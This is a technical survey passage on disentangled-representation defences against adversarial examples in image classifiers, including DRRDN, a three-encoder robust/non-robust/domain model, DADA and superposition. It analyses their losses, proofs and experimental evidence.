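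### A separate part for the domain

Domain information can also be separated from the rest of a representation instead of being removed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) propose a network that does this, the Deep Robust Representation Disentanglement Network (DRRDN), in *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations*. An encoder computes a representation z, and two branches extract a class part u and a domain part v from it. They call v "non-robust", but they describe it as unable to predict the class and able to show whether the input is clean or adversarial, which makes it domain-specific in the terms used here.

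Training combines six losses. In the list, u′ and v′ are the parts extracted from the adversarial version of an image.

- The *class loss* trains a classifier to predict the true label from u and from u′.
- The *domain loss* trains a discriminator Q to tell clean from adversarial inputs, using either part.
- The *fooling loss* holds Q fixed and changes u and u′ so that Q cannot tell them apart.
- The *entropy loss* holds the class classifier fixed and changes v and v′ so that the classifier spreads its prediction evenly over all classes.
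- The *mutual-information loss* reduces the dependence between the two parts.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains a decoder to rebuild z from u and v, and penalises the squared error.

The total is the sum of the six, with adjustable weights on the last two. At test time, the network predicts from the class part alone, and the attacks used in training also target that part.

The mutual-information loss addresses a gap in AAT, where nothing prevents both parts from storing the same information. Since mutual information is too hard to calculate directly, DRRDN estimates it with another small network, T:

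estimate = mean of T(uⱼ, vⱼ) − log( mean of exp T(uⱼ, vₘ) )

The first mean uses the two parts of the same image j, while the second combines the class part of image j with the domain part of a random image m. T learns to maximize the estimate, and the two branches learn to minimize it. If the parts are independent, real pairs have the same distribution as random ones, and the estimate stays near zero. But a small value doesn't prove independence, because with enough data the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information, and T may be too weak to find a dependence that exists.

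### What the proposition guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that, when the domain loss and the fooling loss reach their global minima, the class parts of clean and adversarial images have the same distribution. The proof follows the original analysis of generative adversarial networks. Let p be the distribution of u and p′ the distribution of u′. The best possible discriminator gives a class part the probability

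Q(u) = p(u) / ( p(u) + p′(u) )

of coming from a clean image. Inserting this into the fooling loss gives

2 · JS(p, p′) − log 4

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when p = p′.

The proposition doesn't by itself support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between clean and robust accuracy should shrink. It concerns the distribution over all classes together, so the example of swapped cats and dogs satisfies it perfectly even though accuracy under attack is 0%. In DRRDN, the class loss on adversarial images rules out that solution, so the conclusion depends on a loss that isn't part of the proposition. The proof also assumes a discriminator trained only on class parts, whereas the domain loss trains it on both parts. The proposition is about the class part, so it doesn't show that the domain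 part is free of class information.

### Exchanging the parts

Yang and colleagues tested the separation on MNIST by combining the parts of clean and adversarial images. The decoder rebuilt a representation from each combination. A standard network's classifier, fine-tuned on these combinations, then predicted the digit.

| Class part from | Domain part from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Clean image | 99.31% |
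| Adversarial image | Clean image | 99.02% |
| Clean image | Adversarial image | 95.82% |
| Adversarial image | Adversarial image | 95.01% |

Using the adversarial class part reduces accuracy by 0.29 points, while using the adversarial domain part reduces it by 3.49. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the domain part has captured the effect of the attack.

The result supports that claim but also casts doubt on the separation. If the domain part contained nothing relevant to the class, a classifier fine-tuned on the combinations could ignore it, and swapping it would make no difference. The loss of 3.49 points suggests that the domain part still contains evidence about the digit, which the attack can alter to favor a wrong class. Combining the class part of a 3 with the domain part of a clean 7 would test this directly. If the domain part is irrelevant to the class, the classifier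 should still predict 3.

An ablation on MNIST measured the contribution of two of the six losses:

| Version | 40-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.55% | 96.78% |
| Without the mutual-information loss | 96.88% | 96.25% |
| Without the reconstruction loss | 97.32% | 96.43% |

Both losses help slightly, and the mutual-information loss helps more, by less than half a point. The full method's advantage over TRADES in the same experiments was also small, at 0.60 points under 40 steps and 1.05 under 100. The ablation doesn't cover the domain, fooling and entropy losses, so it doesn't show whether the discriminator game contributes to the robustness.

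### No place for non-robust features

Yang and colleagues assume that a representation consists of robust class information and domain information, and that an attack causes errors by changing the domain information. This is hard to reconcile with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, because the signal that attacks insert predicts the class, so it does not fit the description of domain information.

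Under DRRDN's losses, such a feature fits well in neither part of the representation. In the domain part, it would let the classifier predict the class of clean images, which the entropy loss penalises. In the class part, it would indicate the wrong class on attacked images and so raise the class loss if the classifier used it. But the reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to contain everything in z, so the feature could remain in the class part, where the classifier gives it little weight, or, as the exchange test suggests, survive partly in the domain part.

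The reconstruction loss has a similar effect on information that concerns neither the class nor the domain, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. The model has to encode this information somewhere to reconstruct the image, and the domain part is the natural place because the other losses don't penalise it there. A discriminator's success on the domain part therefore shows that the part contains domain information, but the part may also contain other information. The three-encoder model of Wang, Deng and colleagues has a separate encoder for non-robust features.

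## How is the three-way split trained?

Wang, Deng and colleagues described their three-encoder model in a 2023 preprint and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2024.

### Six vectors from one pair of images

A shared feature extractor G turns an image x into intermediate features f = G(x). Three encoders map f to a robust vector r, a non-robust vector n and a domain-specific vector d, with one encoder for each vector. Training passes every image through the network twice, once clean and once as an adversarial copy x′, which gives f′ and the vectors r′, n′ and d′.

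Suppose x is a photograph of a cat. The six vectors then have these tasks:

| Vector | Input | Class it should indicate | Should it reveal the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Clean | Cat | No |
| r′ | Adversarial | Cat, in the same direction as r | No |
| n | Clean | Cat | No |
| n′ | Adversarial | Any class except cat | No |
| d | Clean | None | Yes, as clean |
| d′ | Adversarial | None | Yes, as adversarial |

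The losses for these tasks are computed using three smaller networks. A classifier C predicts the class from a single vector, a domain discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector came from a clean image, and a decoder R rebuilds f from r, n and d together.

The model's prediction for an image is C(r), so n has no influence on the prediction, whereas in AAT the non-robust part helps to classify clean images. The encoder for n is used only during training, to draw non-robust features away from r. A user who wants only the robust classifier can delete the other two encoders after training.

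In most of the experiments, G has two stages of five residual blocks each, and every encoder adds one more stage. The domain-specific vector has 640 values. These numbers match a WideResNet-34-10, so the model appears to be that network with three copies of its last stage. If so, running the robust classifier alone takes no more compute than running the networks in many of the earlier comparisons.

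### Aligning the robust vectors

The *alignment loss* makes the robust vectors of an image and its adversarial copy similar:

1 − |r · r′| / ( ‖r‖ ‖r′‖ )

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 1 when they are at right angles and 0 when they lie along the same line. The loss depends only on direction, so an attack can still change the length of r, and therefore the classifier's confidence.

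The absolute value is a strange choice because it gives opposite vectors the same perfect score as identical ones. If r′ equals −r, every class score that C computes as a weighted sum changes sign, and the highest score becomes the lowest. The classification loss penalises this, but whenever the angle between the vectors is greater than 90 degrees, the alignment loss pushes them further apart and works against the classification loss.

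The absolute value may never cause this problem in practice. A WideResNet replaces negative activations with zero before its final averaging step, so its representation has no negative values. Two such vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so the absolute value makes no difference. For encoders with negative outputs, it would be better to leave the absolute value out.

### Classification with one reversed gradient

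The *classification loss* is the average of four cross-entropy terms, all with the true label y:

CE( C(r), y ), CE( C(r′), y ), CE( C(n), y ) and CE( C(n′), y )

Training lowers the terms for r, r′ and n as usual. For n′, it multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the non-robust encoder, as in gradient reversal, so the encoder learns to make the true class less likely. As worded, the preprint would apply −λ to all of this encoder's classification gradients, which would also make n wrong on clean images. Its model diagram shows the reversal only for n′, which is clearly what was intended. Wang, Deng and colleagues don't give a value for λ.

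AAT and disentangling fine-tuning train their non-robust parts towards a particular wrong class, whereas gradient reversal only moves n′ away from the correct class.

As in Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning, one problem is that the reversed gradient is weakest when the encoder needs it most, which here is when n′ clearly indicates the true class. The gradient is strongest once the prediction from n′ is already wrong.

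The reversal affects only the encoder's weights, so the classifier C still receives the ordinary gradient from n′. C therefore learns to recognise the true class in n′, while the encoder learns to make that class harder to recognise. If C only had to classify n′, it could always assign equal probabilities, which for ten equally common classes gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. The encoder's best option would then be to remove all class information from n′. But C must also classify r, r′ and n, so it cannot adapt fully to n′, and the encoder can raise the loss further by making n′ misleading. Whether n′ ends up uninformative or misleading depends on λ and the other losses. The difference may matter little for robustness, since equal probabilities worked almost as well as a wrong class in the module of Kim, Cho and colleagues.

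The lack of a specific wrong class also allows a shortcut. The non-robust encoder could identify the true class from robust features, detect whether the image is adversarial, and output the next class on the list if it is. It would then label a clean cat image "cat" and an attacked one "deer", as the classification loss requires, without using any non-robust features. In AAT, the encoder must predict the class that the attack produced, so the shortcut would fail unless that class was next on the list.

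The reversed gradient applies to every adversarial copy, even if the attack failed. Failed attacks are common late in training, since the finished CIFAR-10 model still classifies 57.97% of test images correctly under PGD. A failed attack may have left little evidence for any wrong class, and the shortcut is then one of the few ways the encoder can lower its loss.

### The discriminator game

The discriminator D learns from all six vectors. Its loss is

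− mean of log D(z) over r, n, d − mean of log( 1 − D(z) ) over r′, n′, d′

where z is the vector that D receives. The loss is low when D gives high probabilities to vectors from clean images and low ones to vectors from adversarial images.

Training then holds D fixed and updates the encoders. The robust and non-robust encoders minimise the *fooling loss*:

mean of log D(z) over r, n + mean of log( 1 − D(z) ) over r′, n′

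This is D's own loss for these four vectors with the sign reversed, so whatever makes D more accurate on them makes the fooling loss higher. The domain-specific encoder has the opposite aim and should minimise

− log D(d) − log( 1 − D(d′) )

In the preprint, however, the prime on the second d is missing. The printed loss applies both terms to the same vector:

− log D(d) − log( 1 − D(d) )

This expression is lowest when D(d) = ½, so minimising it would train the domain-specific encoder to produce vectors that D cannot classify, the opposite of the encoder's purpose. With the prime restored, the loss approaches its minimum of zero as D(d) approaches 1 and D(d′) approaches 0. The missing prime is almost certainly a typo, since Wang, Deng and colleagues state the intended aim in words and their discriminator identifies domain-specific vectors almost perfectly.

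Keeping a domain-specific encoder in training helps the discriminator D. *Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2024), which deals with ordinary changes of image style instead of attacks, uses a similar pair of encoders and explains why. A discriminator that sees only features from which training has removed the domain has little left to learn from, so its failure to identify the domain is weak evidence that the information is gone. An encoder that supplies domain information keeps the discriminator accurate. Still, D can learn to classify d and d′ accurately from the patterns in those vectors and miss a different trace of the attack in r′.

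The discriminator D receives no class labels. The three-encoder model depends on this, whereas in feature desensitization the discriminator needs labels to detect swapped classes. The classification loss requires n′ for an attacked cat to indicate another class, while the fooling loss requires n and n′ to look alike across the two domains. Both losses can be satisfied only if n′ for an attacked cat can resemble n for a clean dog. If D received the true class, it would detect the mismatch, and the two losses would conflict. But the missing labels also leave the shortcut open, since the shortcut's output for an attacked cat can look exactly like its output for a clean deer.

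### An independence term without a formula

Wang, Deng and colleagues want the three vectors of an image to depend on each other as little as possible. They add a loss based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* for each pair, which makes three pairs for the clean image and three for the adversarial copy. The preprint gives no formula for it. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q:

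KL(p, q) = Σ p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) )

The vectors r, n and d are not probability distributions, and there are several ways to convert them into distributions. The divergence also depends on the order of p and q, and the preprint doesn't specify that order or whether training should increase or decrease the divergence.

These choices matter because a low KL divergence between two vectors doesn't make them independent. Suppose A and B are separate tosses of a fair coin. Each is heads half the time, so the KL divergence between their distributions is zero. It is still zero if B is a copy of A, even though A then determines B completely. Minimising the divergence would make the vectors more alike, and maximising it would make them different, but different vectors can still carry the same information, as a vector and its negative do.

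A KL divergence can measure dependence if it instead compares the joint distribution of the two quantities with the distribution they would have if they were independent. The result is their mutual information, which is zero for the separate coins and log 2 (about 0.69) for the copy. DRRDN estimates mutual information with an extra network. The three-encoder model has no such network, so its KL term probably compares the vectors directly.

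The gap is most serious for the domain-specific vector, d. Wang, Deng and colleagues state that d should have no association with the class, but only their KL term could keep class information out of d and d′, and its effect is unknown. Their classification loss ignores both vectors, whereas DRRDN uses an entropy loss to remove class information.

### Reconstruction

The *reconstruction loss* is meant to prevent the encoders from discarding information. The decoder R combines the three vectors and tries to recover the intermediate features:

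‖ R(r, n, d) − f ‖₁ + ‖ R(r′, n′, d′) − f′ ‖₁

‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. This loss updates the encoders and the decoder but not G. If it also updated G, the network could make reconstruction easier by producing simpler features. Other losses do update G, though, and can lead it to drop information before the encoders receive it. The reconstruction loss cannot recover that information because it compares the reconstruction only with G's current output.

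The reconstruction loss doesn't control how information is divided among r, n and d. If d contained a full copy of f, the decoder could reconstruct f perfectly from d alone. The discriminator could still identify the domain from d, and the class information in the copy would not increase the classification loss.

### The order of updates

The preprint's algorithm runs through these steps for every batch of images:

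1. Generate an adversarial copy of each image.
2. Compute the six vectors.
3. Update the three encoders with the KL term.
4. Update the robust and non-robust encoders with the classification loss.
5. Update G and the robust encoder with the alignment loss.
6. Update D with its own loss, then hold it fixed and update the encoders and G with their sides of the discriminator game.
7. Update the three encoders and the decoder with the reconstruction loss.

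As written, this procedure would never train the classifier, C. The algorithm lists C among the networks updated in the discriminator step, where none of the losses depends on it, and omits both C and G from the classification step. However, the formula for the classification loss optimises over both, and the training settings mention adversarial training of G, the robust encoder and C with a learning rate of 0.1. Someone reproducing the model should therefore update both G and C in step 4.

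The preprint also doesn't specify which prediction the attack in step 1 targets. The natural choice is the final prediction C(r), as in ordinary adversarial training. An attack on C(n) would probably succeed more often and give the non-robust encoder clearer examples, but it would be a weaker test of the robust encoder.

Because the losses act in separate updates, their balance depends on each component's learning rate and on any loss weights. The preprint reports no weights, and only that the other components learn more slowly than G, the robust encoder and C. Training uses batches of 128 images, lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 105 and 110, and stops early to avoid the drop in robustness that often comes with long adversarial training.

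A larger gap is that Wang, Deng and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a loss. The classification and alignment losses on r and r′ amount to adversarial training with an added penalty on the distance between clean and adversarial features. These losses could make a network robust without the other two encoders. Removing those encoders while keeping everything else the same would show how much the three-way split contributes.

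### Random attack settings

The adversarial copies come from PGD with settings that vary at random during training:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 8 to 12 (out of 255), chosen for each batch |
| Number of steps | 8, 16, 24 or 32 |
| Step size | 2 to 4 (out of 255) |

Wang, Deng and colleagues treat robustness to new attacks as a problem of *domain generalization*, in which a model trained on some domains must work on one it has never seen. The PGD variants are the training domains, and an unfamiliar attack is the unseen domain. Training on more varied attacks should make the encoders depend less on the traces of any one attack.

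The variety is limited, however, because every variant follows the gradient of the same kind of loss and can reach the edge of its budget. Even the weakest combination, 8 steps of size 2, can move a pixel value by 16, which is more than the largest budget. The variants differ mainly in the size of the budget and in how long the attack keeps searching after it reaches the edge. A random search such as Square Attack would be a much less similar domain. Wang, Deng and colleagues also trained versions of the model on the Carlini–Wagner attack and on PGD with a loss that rescaling does not affect, but each version learned from only one kind of attack.

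With the random budget, most of the training attacks are stronger than the usual 8/255. Training with a larger budget often improves robustness at a smaller one but somewhat lowers clean accuracy. Part of any difference between this model and a baseline trained only at 8/255 may therefore come from the budget.

### Where the three parts come from

The design owes much to research on ordinary domains, which had already gone beyond a simple split into class and domain. Wang, Deng and colleagues cite DIVA, a 2020 model that learns separate spaces for the domain, the class and all remaining variation. A closer precedent comes from Peng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Agnostic Learning with Disentangled Representations*. They had labelled images from one source domain and unlabelled images from several target domains, mixed together without any record of which was which. Their model,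 DADA, divides the features of an image into three parts:

- *Domain-invariant features* predict the class and look the same in every domain.
- *Domain-specific features* reveal whether an image comes from the source or the targets.
- *Class-irrelevant features* hold other content, such as the background.

DADA trains these parts with several of the same tools. A classifier learns to predict the labels of the source images. DADA then holds the classifier fixed and changes the class-irrelevant features until the classifier can no longer predict the class from them. Similarly, a domain discriminator learns to predict the domain from the domain-invariant features, while those features are trained to make it fail. A decoder rebuilds the original features.

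The two models treat the remaining part differently. Wang, Deng and colleagues divide the domain-invariant features into robust and non-robust ones and have no part for class-irrelevant content, which probably ends up in the domain-specific part, as in DRRDN.

DADA also has a more precise independence loss. It uses a network to estimate mutual information, as DRRDN does later, but only between the domain-invariant features and each of the other two parts. The loss doesn't separate the domain-specific features from the class-irrelevant ones. Those two have to overlap, because the decoder must be able to rebuild the original features from the domain-invariant part together with *either* of them. The overlap does no harm, since DADA uses only the domain-invariant features for classification. The three-encoder model tries to make all three parts independent and rebuilds the features from all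 of them at once.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of adding their components one after another. They used five digit-image datasets, taking each in turn as the source and testing on the other four. The figures are averages over the five choices of source.

| Version | Accuracy on the target domains |
|---|---|
| Trained on the source only | 47.5% |
| With class-irrelevant features separated | 54.9% |
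| With domain-specific features also separated | 57.5% |
| With feature lengths also kept near a common value | 60.4% |
| With reconstruction also added | 62.3% |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, came with separating class-irrelevant features, which the three-encoder model does not do. This step was added first, and the first component added often gets the most credit, so its share may be exaggerated. Separating the domain-specific features added 2.6 points on average but lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 45.4% when the source was USPS, a set of handwritten digits from US mail. The experiment did not isolate the mutual-information loss, so it cannot show whether replacing that loss with a vague KL term would matter.

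These gains may not carry over to adversarial examples. Digits from house numbers and from handwriting have very different backgrounds, which can mislead a classifier trained on one and applied to the other. An adversarial copy has almost the same background as its original, so there is less reason to separate the background out. In adversarial training, every adversarial image also comes with its clean original and its true label, so r and r′ can be aligned image by image. Peng and colleagues lacked this advantage, so DADA can only make the target features as a whole resemble the source features.

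### Later models

*Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* uses a similar three-way split. It separates domain-specific from domain-invariant features, then divides the invariant ones into those that may cause the class label and those that merely occur with it. The second division resembles the one between robust and non-robust features, but it concerns misleading correlations in the data and does not use adversarial attacks to sort the features.

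In work on adversarial examples, the three-way split seems to have had few if any direct successors in 2025 and 2026. Recent methods tend to model one unwanted kind of feature and keep the rest. The unwanted features are confused features in disentangling fine-tuning and pseudo-robust features in ADAPT. *An Effective Adversarial Defense Framework* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) returned to the discriminator game, using a generator and a discriminator to separate robust features.

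## Do the separated parts contain what their names say?

Wang, Deng and colleagues want their model's three vectors to be independent, but the robust and non-robust vectors of a clean image must share some information because both have to predict the same class.

### The information that two class-relevant parts must share

Let I(r; n) be the mutual information between the robust part r and the non-robust part n, in bits. By the *data-processing inequality*, computing something from r cannot add information about n. Suppose each part determines the class y of a clean image, so that y = a(r) for some function a and y = b(n) for some function b. Applying the inequality once to each part gives

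I(r; n) ≥ I( a(r); n ) ≥ I( a(r); b(n) ) = I(y; y) = H(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify it. For ten equally common classes it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. No architecture or loss can push the shared information below this value while both parts still determine the class.

Real parts make mistakes, which lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. In general,

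I(r; n) ≥ I(r; y) + I(n; y) − H(y)

If one part of a representation correctly classifies 90% of images from ten balanced classes, it contains at least 2.5 bits of information about the label. Two such parts therefore share at least 1.7 bits.

On attacked images the limit can be much lower, since r′ should indicate the true class and n′ a wrong one. If every wrong class is equally likely, knowing the wrong class rules out one class in ten, which gives 0.15 bits of information. If the attack always maps each class to a different wrong class, such as cat to dog and dog to horse, the wrong class determines the true one and the limit is again 3.32 bits.

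A weaker condition, independence *given the class*, avoids the conflict. It requires only that, among images of the same class, knowing one part doesn't help predict the other. The example with seven features meets this condition. On clean inputs, a vote over the three large numbers and a vote over the four small ones are each right 89.6% of the time, and they agree on 81% of inputs. If the votes were independent overall, they would agree on only half. But among inputs with the same label, the second vote is no more likely to be right when the first is right.

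Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, calculated the effect of requiring a model to satisfy the stronger condition. Their linear model receives noisy measurements of two attributes whose correlation is 0.8 and stores a separate value for each attribute. They tested it on data where the attributes were uncorrelated.

| Training objective | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
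|---|---|---|
| Predict both attributes | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the two values independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them independent given each attribute | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With the prediction loss alone, the model uses each attribute to help predict the other, which stops working when the correlation disappears, so full labels are not enough to separate the two. Requiring independence is worse, because independent predictions cannot match correlated targets. Requiring only conditional independence removes just the dependence that the correlation doesn't explain.

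The robust and non-robust parts of a clean image are a more extreme case because they have the same target. A loss that made them independent would have to remove class information from at least one of them. The KL term in the three-encoder model may not remove this information, but only because it probably doesn't measure dependence.

DRRDN's estimator compares the two parts of one image with parts taken from different images. Choosing the second image from the same class would make it test whether the two parts are independent given the class, which is the right thing to measure. Funke and colleagues also base their method on shuffling parts between images.

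DRRDN avoids the conflict because its second part, the domain part, should contain no class information. Every clean image has one adversarial copy, so class and domain are independent, and the two parts can have zero mutual information if the second contains only domain information. But the reconstruction loss also preserves other content, such as the water behind a ship. If that content ended up in the domain part, it would reveal the class and make the two parts dependent again.

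### Vectors that both hide and reveal the domain

Another result from the three-encoder model seems to conflict with how it was trained. Its fooling loss is meant to remove from the non-robust vectors any sign of whether an image is clean or adversarial. Yet when Wang, Deng and colleagues plotted these vectors for pictures of frogs, the clean and adversarial ones formed visibly separate groups. They present this as evidence that the feature separation works.

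Both can be true because the discriminator receives no class labels, so the vector of an attacked frog image can be indistinguishable from that of a clean dog image. If every attack succeeds and the wrong classes are evenly spread, the region for each class contains as many adversarial vectors as clean ones, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

The discriminator can do badly even if the spread is slightly uneven. If 15% of attacked images end up in the "cat" region, compared with 10% of clean ones, labeling every vector there adversarial and every other vector clean is only 52.5% accurate. A plot of a single class cannot show whether the fooling loss worked, because that would require a discriminator's accuracy on the non-robust vectors of all classes together.

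The same example complicates the goal of making all three vectors independent. Over all classes, the non-robust vector carries no information about the domain, so it can be independent of the domain-specific vector. Among frogs alone, both vectors identify the domain, so they can't be independent. The robust and non-robust vectors both carry information about the label, so they are dependent over all classes but can be independent within one class. All three pairs can be independent only among images of one class and one domain. The model computes its independence loss separately for clean and adversarial images, but not separately for each class.

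### What the removed part can still predict

In disentangling fine-tuning, the network keeps one part, f₁, and the other part, f₂, should hold only the features an attack has confused. Zhou and colleagues passed each part to the final classifier and measured the accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | Network | Kept part f₁ | Removed part f₂ | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.88% | 39.05% | 45.83 |
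| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 35.97% | 51.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 88.08% | 46.89% | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 65.69% | 58.17% | 7.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 67.45% | 56.17% | 11.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 68.51% | 62.84% | 5.67 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 57.41% | 48.78% | 8.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-34-10 | 63.89% | 55.15% | 8.74 |

They take the lower accuracy of f₂ as a sign that the method extracted the confused features, which is a generous reading of the CIFAR-100 results. Guessing among 100 classes gives 1% accuracy, so f₂, at 58.17%, contains most of what the classifier needs to recognise a clean image.

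Confused features are supposed to come only from the attack, so the part meant to hold them, f₂, should not have high accuracy on clean images, though a part meant to hold non-robust features could. The wrong-label loss applies only to attacked images, so nothing directly controls what f₂ contains when the input is clean.

The paper's explanation for CIFAR-100 is that small images and many classes make it hard to learn a feature space organised clearly enough for a linear block to divide. The number of classes seems to matter more than the image size, because the differences are almost as small on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images twice as wide and high. The differences may be small because, with many classes, the most likely wrong class is often very similar to the true one, such as "oak tree" for a maple. Features that indicate an oak on an attacked image may then still favour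 "maple tree" on a clean one. Another possible reason is that the block producing f₂ hasn't learned its task, because its loss has a weight of only 0.05. Measuring how often f₂ predicts the intended wrong label on attacked images would help decide between these explanations.

Even the CIFAR-10 figures probably understate what f₂ contains. Both parts are linear functions of the same vector h, with f₁ = D₁h and f₂ = D₂h, and D₂ is a square matrix. If D₂ is invertible, as square matrices usually are, then

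f₁ = D₁ D₂⁻¹ f₂

so f₂ contains everything in f₁. The accuracies in the table show what the existing classifier can read from each part. A new classifier trained on f₂ could in principle match the accuracy of f₁ exactly. To remove information, training would have to make D₂ singular, or so nearly singular that some directions practically vanish, and none of the losses requires this.

### Why t-SNE plots are weak evidence

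Much of the other evidence for separation comes from t-SNE plots. *t-SNE* turns vectors with hundreds of values into points on a plane, placing close neighbours near each other. These plots can show that groups exist, but they are a poor test of what a vector contains.

In the frog plot by Wang, Deng and colleagues, robust and non-robust vectors lie in different regions. Two encoders with different weights would produce this separation even if their outputs contained the same information. For example, reordering the values of every robust vector in the same way would create a second group of points elsewhere on the plot without changing the information. The robust vectors of clean and attacked frogs overlap, but the alignment loss trains them to point in the same direction, so the overlap mainly confirms that training reduced this loss.

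Overlap doesn't prove that the vectors lack information about the domain either. An attack might shift one of a vector's 640 values slightly but consistently. This would hardly change which vectors are neighbours, but a classifier could use the shift to recognise attacked images.

Another plot shows the domain-specific vectors of 500 images and their adversarial copies in two well-separated groups. This supports the claim that the vectors reveal the domain, but the points are coloured only by domain, so the plot doesn't show whether the vectors also contain the class. On that question, Wang, Deng and colleagues offer a heat map of the image regions that influence the discriminator, but it doesn't show what information the network takes from those regions.

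Zhou and colleagues use t-SNE to compare the features of attacked images before the split with f₁, the part that is kept. The boundaries between classes are clearer in f₁, but the classification loss trains f₁ to separate the classes, so one would expect this even if the confused features were still there. They do not plot f₂, the part whose contents are in doubt.

Wang, Deng and colleagues also ran a test in which they replaced the final classifier with a vote among the 50 nearest training vectors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 58.1% with the vote and 58.0% with the original classifier, which supports their claim that the robustness comes from the features. But the test covers only the robust part, and networks without separate parts also gave similar results with either classifier.

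A better test would freeze the finished network and train new classifiers, called *probes*, on each part. The classifiers must be new because the encoders learned to cause errors only in the original discriminator. The table lists the probe results to expect if the names are accurate.

| Part | Task for the probe | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Predict the class while an attack targets the network and the probe together | Well above guessing |
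| Robust | Tell clean from adversarial, given the true class | No better than guessing |
| Non-robust | Predict the true class of clean and attacked images with one rule | Well above guessing on clean images, but not on attacked ones |
| Domain-specific | Tell clean from adversarial | Well above guessing |
| Domain-specific | Predict the class | No better than guessing |

The non-robust probe has to use the same rule for clean and attacked images. If attacks usually made the network classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats, a probe trained only on attacked images could learn to reverse the labels, and its success would be misleading.

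Each probe also needs enough capacity, because a linear probe can miss information that a small neural network would find. Testing with an attack that wasn't used to train the encoders would show whether a part hides the domain in general or only the traces of PGD.

Probes on single parts don't measure how much two parts overlap. To test this, another classifier could be trained to tell whether a robust and a non-robust vector come from the same image or from two images of the same class and domain. If it succeeded, the two vectors of an image would share information beyond the label. Exchanging parts between images, as in the DRRDN experiment, would also test which part the prediction depends on.

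### What labels and paired images can settle

Research on disentanglement outside adversarial robustness shows why such tests matter. Many disentanglement methods try to recover, from images alone, the separate factors that produced them, such as an object's shape and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

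The problem already arises with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow a standard normal distribution. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, and each depends on both z₁ and z₂. A model that generates images from z₁ and z₂ has an equivalent that generates the same images from u₁ and u₂. No amount of image data can show which pair is the true one, and a method that separates one pair must mix the other. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many completely mixed alternatives with the same distribution.

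*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the theorem and notes that the theorem does not rule out success in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but only if the method contains the right assumptions.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

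The methods they studied produce a probability distribution for each image. Most are trained so that the values in random samples from it are uncorrelated, but users normally take its mean as the representation. Stronger regularisation made the samples less correlated but generally made the means more correlated. A low value for a loss that penalises dependence is therefore reassuring only if the loss is computed on the same vectors that the finished model uses.

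Methods for adversarial robustness have more information because they use class labels, domain labels and an attacked copy of every clean image. Each clean image and its attacked copy are a pair of grouped examples, which Locatello and colleagues suggest as a promising form of weak supervision. In AAT, the attacked copies determine which encoder becomes the robust one.

Labels specify what a part must predict but don't limit what else it may contain, and paired images show only what one attack changes. The methods have no label for content unrelated to the class or the domain, such as an object's position, so where that content ends up in the representation depends on the architecture and on chance.

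### When features share dimensions

Separating features is harder still under superposition, when a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and because the directions cannot all be at right angles, activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If a "dog" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated directions, raising each of those features by 0.05 raises the "dog" reading by 0.5.

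Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small linear networks that had to pass evidence for many classes through a few dimensions. Under their formula, the best attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how its direction overlaps with the boundary between the true and the target class. PGD found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is unsurprising because PGD follows the gradient, which gives the best direction in a linear network. It is more informative that the attacks alter evidence for unrelated classes, which wouldn't help if all the directions were at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial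 vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training.

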